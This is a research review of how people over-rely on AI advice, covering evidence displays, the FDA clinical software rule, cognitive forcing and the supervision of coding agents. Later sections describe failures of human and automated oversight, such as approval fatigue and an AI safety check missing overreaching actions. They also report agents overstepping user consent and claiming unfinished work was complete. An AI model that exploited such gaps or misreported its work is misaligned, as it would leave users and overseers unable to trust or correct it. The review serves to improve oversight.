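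Opening the links is unlikely to explain the whole effect. When the AI was wrong, people were right about 8 points more often with sources than without. They opened a source on about a quarter of those questions, so reading could explain the whole gain only if it raised accuracy on that quarter by 32 points. Those people would then have been right only about 5% of the time without sources, which is implausible because people who weren't given sources were right 19.5% of the time. Perhaps the links reminded some people that the answer might need checking. One drawback was that when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

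Explanations did occasionally expose an error. The one with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil also included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three questions produced contradictions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Better models probably produce fewer contradictions, which would leave readers with fewer such clues.

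#### Putting the evidence on the page

Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, half of which the AI got right. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty, and could click to reveal two evidence documents on the same page. Depending on the group, people also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, or no real explanation. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

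About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three opened none. Participants said they had based their decision on the evidence 67.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the explanation, 41.1% for the verdict and 31.0% for the certainty figure. Evidence ranked first in all three groups, but in the group that saw explanations of the AI's certainty, its lead over the explanations was small and not statistically significant.

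Putting the evidence on the page probably explains some of the difference from the 22% to 28% in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies also used different tasks. People checking an AI's verdict on a disputed claim may have felt more obliged to read than people answering trivia questions.

A small pilot study gives another hint that people like to use evidence when it is readily available. The researchers first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, but after three sessions they noticed that people often just read the documents and ignored the AI. They then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict and limited each claim to five minutes, so that people would pay more attention to the AI.

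Participants in the main experiment accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped. Choosing to do more research is also easier than finding the right answer.

Explanations drew attention away from the documents. Among people who had no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less. The correlation was modest, but it suggests that the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict are also less likely to look at evidence that might correct it.

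### The US rule on clinical software

US law applies a version of this principle to software that advises doctors. Since 2016, some of this software has been exempt from regulation as a medical device, according to the page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. To be exempt, software must work with medical information such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

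The FDA updated its guidance twice in January 2026. The current version, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), replaced the earlier one on 29 January. It is not binding, but it describes what the agency thinks a professional needs for an independent review. The software or its labelling should explain in plain language how the developer built the algorithm, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected. The guidance also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most important information first.

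Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its output. The guidance also states that automation bias gets worse when people must act quickly. For instance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The National Law Review points out that many health care settings could count as time-critical, so developers of such tools still risk having to follow the device rules.

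This rule requires access to the evidence but still allows the software to give a verdict, such as a ranked list of treatments. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the 2026 guidance is also more openly permissive than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

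A tool could therefore satisfy the review condition by showing a recommendation with the reasoning and facts behind it. In the DeepMind experiment, a similar combination did the most harm when the AI was wrong. The size of that harm may be different for doctors, who have expertise that online raters lack. But the condition depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, and a busy doctor may not do so.

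The rules for newer systems are unsettled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

### Misleading and missing evidence

An AI that shows evidence without a verdict still influences people, because it selects the evidence. In the DeepMind experiment, raters with the evidence-only display did not see the AI's majority verdict, but their evidence came from one of the attempts that had reached it. Their error-catching rate did not fall, so any slant in the selection did little damage. However, the researchers had trained the assistant to look for evidence on both sides, and raters could see its other search results and do their own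 research. A system that had learned to persuade people might choose quotations whose slant is much harder to detect.

Accurate quotations can also mislead. The DeepMind assistant automatically checked that each quotation matched its source, which prevents invented quotations but not selective ones. One claim in the experiment by Warren and colleagues was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. It came from a meme that quoted a passage about wind power out of context. The original passage said that a poorly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Quoting only the part about poor sites would be accurate word for word but would support a false conclusion. Showing the surrounding text, or looking for evidence on the other side, would make this kind of error easier to notice.

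Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, particularly in documents longer or more complex than those in their study. They removed source names to keep participants from relying on familiar brands. Participants then tried to guess each document's reliability from its style, and some gave more credit to documents with statistics. Showing where a quotation comes from at least gives people a better basis for judging it.

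The sources an AI cites may not support its answer. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study finding that popular AI search engines often made statements their sources did not support, and another in which ChatGPT invented references on medical topics. Those systems are now well out of date, so their error rates may not apply to current ones. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which probably made them more useful than unchecked sources would have been. An evidence-only display avoids part of this problem because it shows quotations without an AI-written statement that they might fail to support, but a quotation can still be irrelevant to the question.

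Reading evidence also takes time. Every form of assistance in the DeepMind experiment slowed raters down, and they took much longer with quotations than when working unaided. They took longest with search results alone, which did not improve accuracy, so a large part of the AI's contribution seems to be selecting the useful passages. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a wrong answer raised the average time per question from about 53 seconds to 83. Routing can limit the time spent reading. With a threshold of 62%, people had to read the evidence for only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15%.

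In some tasks there is little to quote as evidence. For example, no text can settle whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer. Software can mark the part of the image that deserves attention, but the mark is in effect a verdict. Evidence is also of limited use to people who cannot interpret it, such as a patient reading a table of drug trial results. A programmer can check AI-written code more easily, because running the code can produce evidence that no document contains.

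## Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer

Software that marks mammograms has to show something close to a verdict, but its designers can choose when to show it. The timing matters because of anchoring, in which seeing a verdict first shifts a person's own judgement towards it. The sign of anchoring is that the same advice influences people more when they see it before making their own judgement than when they see it afterwards. A change of mind alone isn't enough to show anchoring, because it is sensible to move towards good advice.

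*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of judging before seeing the AI's output. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional reading, then saw the same output and could revise. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and added a red flag to those scoring at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who read the X-ray first.

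The flag itself seems to have influenced what radiologists reported. An AI that is 59% confident in one finding and 61% confident in another has nearly the same evidence for both, but it flags only the second. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Those who read the images before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%, a jump about half as large. Most of the anchoring was on findings that were not urgent. The two groups reported almost the same share of flagged critical findings, perhaps because radiologists looked harder when the animal's life was at stake.

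Anchoring can change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared a tool that recommends an answer with one that helps people test hypotheses. Accuracy was the same, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before reaching a judgement, which changed the errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

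### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think about a case before they accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before acting on a first impression. An AI system can make people record their own answer first, delay its answer to give them time to form a view, or give help only on request. It can also make them answer a question about its output before they approve it.

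*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought the method into research on AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is a rough calculation from the other two.

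| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught errors, and they accepted 48% of the wrong suggestions instead of 64%. They still caught far fewer errors than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected more of the AI's right answers. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, forcing would lower average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

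When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. This is awkward for a company that wants people to use its product, since customers may choose the version that leads them to miss more of the AI's errors.

Forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, though they also disliked it more. With forcing, the half of participants who scored higher on this trait got the whole replacement right in 11% of the cases where the AI was wrong, up from 2%. The lower-scoring half went from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. But on the easier question of which ingredient to remove, the two halves improved by 21 and 17 points, so the benefit was not limited to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

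### When checking is worth the effort

Buçinca and colleagues started from the view that people mostly rely on mental shortcuts and need a push to think. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people make a choice, though not always a conscious one. They weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, a person checks when

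*C* < *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong and *L* is the loss from an uncaught error. (This assumes that a check always finds and fixes the error. If it works only half the time, the right-hand side halves.)

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI that picked the wrong one about 20% of the time. In one study, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. At 50 cents, checking the AI's answer was worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents. The usual pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so someone who valued their time at that rate should have been willing to check for up to 30 seconds. At 1 cent, checking was worth only 0.2 cents, or about half a second of checking. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher, as the account predicts.

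The same calculation shows why people check accurate systems less. If the AI had been wrong only 1% of the time, checking for a 50-cent reward would have been worth half a cent, or 1.5 seconds of the person's time. Skipping a longer check would be reasonable given their pay. But *L* is the loss to the person checking, which may be much smaller than the harm an error does to a patient or customer.

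On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. If following the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the effort of checking, *C*, stays the same, and people who would have skipped the check still skip it. The researchers tested this with one explanation that highlighted the AI's route on the maze and another that listed its moves in words, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

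Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, compared with showing only the answer. They made no difference in small mazes, since people could easily solve them on their own. Written directions did not help at any size, because people had to trace each move on the maze. In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

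These explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model can give a fluent, consistent argument for a wrong answer, which is one reason to show quotations that people can check quickly instead. Higher rewards also don't always stop people from being misled. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the AI's reasoning and verdict still misled them.

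Cognitive forcing makes the AI's answer easier to check, because people have already done most of the work by reaching their own answer and only have to compare the two. If the answers agree, they have some reassurance. If the answers differ, they know at least one is wrong but still have to decide which.

### Tests with language models

When a language model writes a long document, people can rarely produce their own version first, so researchers have tried asking questions before approval. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft that followed it, and three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated whether the output was ready to use, then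 went through one of four versions of the next step:

- identifying an assumption behind a step in the plan
- choosing the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed
- answering both of these questions
- clicking a "Proceed" button.

They then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. People who had looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who had considered a failed step missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed". Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. Participants still found the question about a failed step more helpful, so their preferences again did not match how well the questions worked.

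A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, gives the opposite ranking, with the assumptions group significantly less accurate than the "Proceed" group. However, it also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. Perhaps the researchers accidentally swapped right and wrong answers in this analysis. If so, it would be evidence that looking for assumptions helps. Until someone clears this up, the experiment only weakly supports asking a question at all.

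In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants first chose an answer alone, then could change it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map showing which parts of the image had influenced another model's answer.

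| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate without making them more confident. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The interface listed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%. If the AI did about that well on these puzzles, participants would have scored far higher by accepting every answer. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

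Everyone in that study answered before seeing the AI's answer, so it cannot show whether answering first helped. Explanations can still help in some cases. The same researchers gave 80 other people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 60%. People who saw only its answers were 48.5% accurate, while those who also saw its explanations were 72.5% accurate, better than the AI alone. Explanations raised the error-catching rate from 27.5% to 47.5%.

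The cost-benefit account plausibly explains the difference. Readers can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but they have to match a description of a visual pattern to the picture, much like tracing written directions through a maze. With only 20 people in each LSAT group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### AI as a second reader

In medical imaging, a system that shows its output only after the radiologist has read the image is called a second reader. The experiment with veterinary radiologists compared this with showing the output from the start. The rows on clear findings cover the findings radiologists were least likely to disagree about, where the answer key is most reliable.

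| | AI shown from the start | AI as second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy, clear findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy, clear findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

When people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, its wrong answers hurt their accuracy slightly less, but its right answers also helped slightly less. With only 19 participants, these differences could be due to chance. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so both groups would have done better on average by agreeing with it more.

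Radiologists who read first, before seeing the AI's answer, changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements, and only 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They rated the AI as less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer may have made them feel the question was settled.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors saw the analysis from a version of GPT-4 first, while others gave their own answers first. Overall scores did not differ significantly. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher. Since the AI alone outscored both groups, anchoring on its answers would usually have helped. The trial did not report separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong, where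 answering first should help most.

The trial also found that a doctor's answers can anchor a language model's. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answers, its list fully matched doctors' initial diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. Agreement gives false reassurance when the AI is repeating the doctor's diagnoses. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a similar influence in its title. The obvious remedy is for the system to generate its answer before it receives the doctor's, and show it only after the doctor has answered.

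### The costs of answering first

Judging first adds less time than one might expect. It added no measurable time for the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because those who saw the AI's output from the start spent longer considering it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. The gap grew from 57 to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions. A fixed 30-second wait, by contrast, adds 30 seconds to every case, including the many that the AI gets right.

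People may also put less thought into their first answers once the step becomes routine. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour, so neither could show whether people still think carefully after months of use. They might start typing any answer just to reveal the AI's, much as people can click through an AI agent's approval prompts without reading them. In the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors who knew that AI suggestions were coming gave worse first answers than doctors who had no AI, which hints at this problem. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would reduce the time and irritation, but the system would have to predict which cases those are, for instance from its own uncertainty.

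The most serious drawback is that people keep wrong first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person correctly in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. People kept about 14 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected and gave up about 3 right ones, so ignoring good advice led to roughly five times as many wrong answers as following bad advice. These figures leave out cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, which comparing their answers would not reveal.

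Berger and colleagues propose letting someone other than the person who answered first decide whether to switch to the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by recombining answers that people had given without AI. The method beat giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 points on average, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

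This method was more accurate than AI advice on average but worse at catching the AI's errors. It raised accuracy by about 10 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 12 points when the AI was wrong. Tiebreakers often made the same mistakes as the AI and rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the gains outweighed the losses unless accepting a wrong AI answer did about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The tiebreaker's accuracy also mattered. When the first person was in the least accurate third, the method beat AI advice by 17 points with a tiebreaker from the most accurate third, but did about a point worse than AI advice with one from the least accurate third.

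## Helping people catch and reverse errors

Most experiments so far have asked people to judge one answer at a time. An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, and some take effect before anyone checks them. Its supervisor may therefore need to stop or undo an error as well as notice it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work.

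### A coding task from plan to finished change

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to stop an online shop from emailing some customers two receipts. In this invented example, something could go wrong at every stage:

| Stage | Possible error | What the developer can do | What remains if they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | The agent has access to the live customer database, which it doesn't need | Remove the access | A risk, but no damage yet |
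| Plan | The agent proposes deleting duplicate customer accounts, but the fault is in the email code | Correct the plan | A wrong plan, but no damage yet |
| Approval prompt | The agent asks to run a command that deletes the accounts | Refuse | Lost accounts, unless there is a backup |
| Work in progress | The agent starts rewriting unrelated payment code | Stop the agent | Unwanted edits, which the developer can reverse |
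| Finished change | Customers get one receipt, but refund emails have stopped | Read the changed code and test it | A fault that the developer can fix, and customers who never got their emails |

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. They set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. They mostly gave it small tasks, which may have made watching seem unnecessary. One developer found that redirecting an agent that had gone off course didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Asking an agent to fix a mistake also meant reviewing the whole change again, since the agent might have altered something else.

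The developers took shortcuts when reviewing finished work. Several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and several took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Either shortcut could fail in the receipts example. The agent might depart from its plan, and a test that only counted receipts would pass even though refund emails had stopped. One developer, who had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

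Those interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents were less capable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer, but developers may also be worse at noticing them.

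### Why approving every step fails

An agent can ask permission before each action that could do harm, but this safeguard leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

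Most of the commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Plans also give people more to disagree with, such as the choice of method. But there are so many prompts that reading them all carefully takes a long time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer needs 15 seconds to understand each one, they would spend more than four hours reading for every dangerous command they met. On the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, many people will decide that this is not worth it. The agent also waits while they read, so careful review slows down the work they wanted to speed up.

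Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if approving becomes a habit. However, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, so habit may not explain all of it. The testers were also working in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own files, although they knew they were being evaluated.

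Developers' own accounts also suggest that they skip checks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be reasonable, so these figures do not measure mistakes.

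Developers who reviewed their agent's code carefully did not reliably do the same with its approval prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the code cannot replace reading the prompts, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to read prompts less closely, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

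Experienced users seem to move away from approving individual steps. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in can work for a misguided edit, but it is too late if the agent has already deleted accounts.

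### Design measures

#### Asking only about consequential steps

If people have limited attention, designers can reserve it for the actions that matter most. Wu and colleagues propose letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones, forbidding some altogether, and previewing what an action will change. These are suggestions for future research, and they have not yet tested their hypothesis that people read prompts less closely as the number grows. People caught fewer errors as Anthropic's experiment went on, which suggests that fewer prompts would help, but the experiment did not vary the number of prompts.

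Many users already reduce the number of approval prompts themselves, but they often allow too much. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule to approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules approved any program written in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

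#### Automatic checks before human review

An automatic check can examine every action and leave people only the cases that need judgement. Anthropic has tested one such check, called auto mode, more thoroughly than any of the other measures here, and in August 2026 made it the default in Claude Code for most non-enterprise subscribers. Auto mode uses a separate AI model to block risky actions. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

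In the version described in Anthropic's earlier post, a fast filter flags actions that look risky, and a slower review decides whether to block them. On 10,000 real actions, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the filter and review together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the review raised the share missed from about 7% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

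In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 15% of the commands it blocked but only six of the 116 it missed, or 5%, which raised the total caught to 943. People were not especially good at the cases the AI got wrong, which was also true of the low-confidence questions in the routing test by Xu and colleagues.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the result depends on which dangerous commands the company chose. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also attacked the check with synthetic examples built to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

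Data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

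#### Reviewing a whole batch of changes

In batch review, the agent finishes a self-contained piece of work and then shows all its changes together. Developers usually read them as a diff, a display of the lines added and removed. In the receipts example, a developer could see that the agent had edited the payment code as well as the email code. This might be hard to notice from a series of separate prompts.

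*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends batch review to reduce fatigue but does not test it. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers indirect support. Developers who read diffs were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, including destructive commands and access to private data. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely to read them.

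Large batches, however, are hard to review. In the same survey, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes spread over many files, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Batch review also comes after the agent has acted, so it is safe only for actions that the developer can reverse.

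#### Checkpoints and reversible actions

A checkpoint is a saved state the developer can return to. Version control provides checkpoints for code by keeping earlier versions of every file. Auto mode's check ignores edits inside the project folder because developers can use version control to review and reverse them later. A sandbox is an isolated copy of the working environment that keeps the agent's mistakes away from live systems.

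Wu and colleagues propose extending checkpoints to actions other than code changes. When they asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 34 of 175 answers (19%) mentioned ways to limit or undo damage. Undo is a standard tool, but none of these studies measured whether better undo reduces lasting harm from agents. Better undo should reduce the loss from an error that someone notices late, so it is reasonable to check less at the time. It doesn't help when nobody notices the error, or when the action is irreversible, such as sending an email or publishing confidential code.

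#### Comparing logs with the agent's summary

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a summary of what it did, but the summary may be wrong. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents report that work was complete when parts were missing or broken. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about glancing over the work to confirm that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". This check catches an error only if the agent's account is accurate.

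A log of the commands an agent actually ran provides a record independent of its summary. If the agent reports that all tests passed, reviewers should be able to check the log to see that it ran them and what the results were. Mitchell and colleagues suggest auditing summaries against logs in this way, but only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited agents' actions. None of these studies tested whether comparing summaries with logs helps human reviewers.

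In Anthropic's auto mode, the model that checks an agent's commands sees them and the user's messages but not the agent's explanations, so that the explanations can't influence its decision. When Anthropic also gave the checking model the agent's messages and the results of its commands, it performed worse on cases of overreach. This resembles Jain and colleagues' finding that an AI's reasoning made people worse at catching its errors, although Anthropic's comparison did not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the command results.

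#### Planting known errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose watching for warning signs, such as a reviewer who spends less and less time on each case but approves the same share.

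Anthropic's experiment showed that planting an error can measure whether people catch errors. It did not test whether planting errors regularly makes reviewers more careful. Regular planting might help, since people have more reason to look for errors when they are common and missing one has consequences. But reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors and still miss real ones.

An organisation can learn little about any one reviewer from a handful of planted errors. If a reviewer catches two out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The organisation would need to plant many more errors or pool results across a team. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

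### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible flaws and leaves the decision to the reviewer. An early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. People who used it found more problems than people working alone, but no more than CriticGPT found by itself. They did report fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, so they contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms.

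*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who have agents review code several times before reading it themselves, and who set up some checks to run automatically. They keep human review partly because, in their experience, "agents and humans catch different types of errors". Adding a person helps only if this is true, which is plausible, but the developers are reporting an impression rather than a measured result. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught very few dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. However, those testers were approving single commands in the middle of a task, and a developer reading a finished change may do better.

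Only 12% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence that the agents are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Auto mode goes further than a critic because it blocks the action. Anthropic's testers never saw its warnings, so the experiment cannot show whether a person who sees a specific objection to a command decides better than the check alone. CriticGPT's results suggest the person might help most by overruling false alarms.

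### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's supervisor must follow a long, fast stream of plans, commands and results, yet has little to do except approve. The supervisor's attention drifts, and over time they get less practice at the work they are judging. They become less ready to catch the agent's errors, which become rarer and harder to spot as agents improve.

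This argument combines a short-term claim about attention with a long-term claim about skill. People caught errors at a lower rate late in Anthropic's sessions, which supports the claim about attention but not the one about skill, because programmers don't lose their ability within a single session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence on skill comes from other uses of AI.

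#### Careless approvals as training data

A feedback loop could also weaken human oversight. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove of their work. A tired supervisor may approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident, simplified output, which supervisors will then examine even less.

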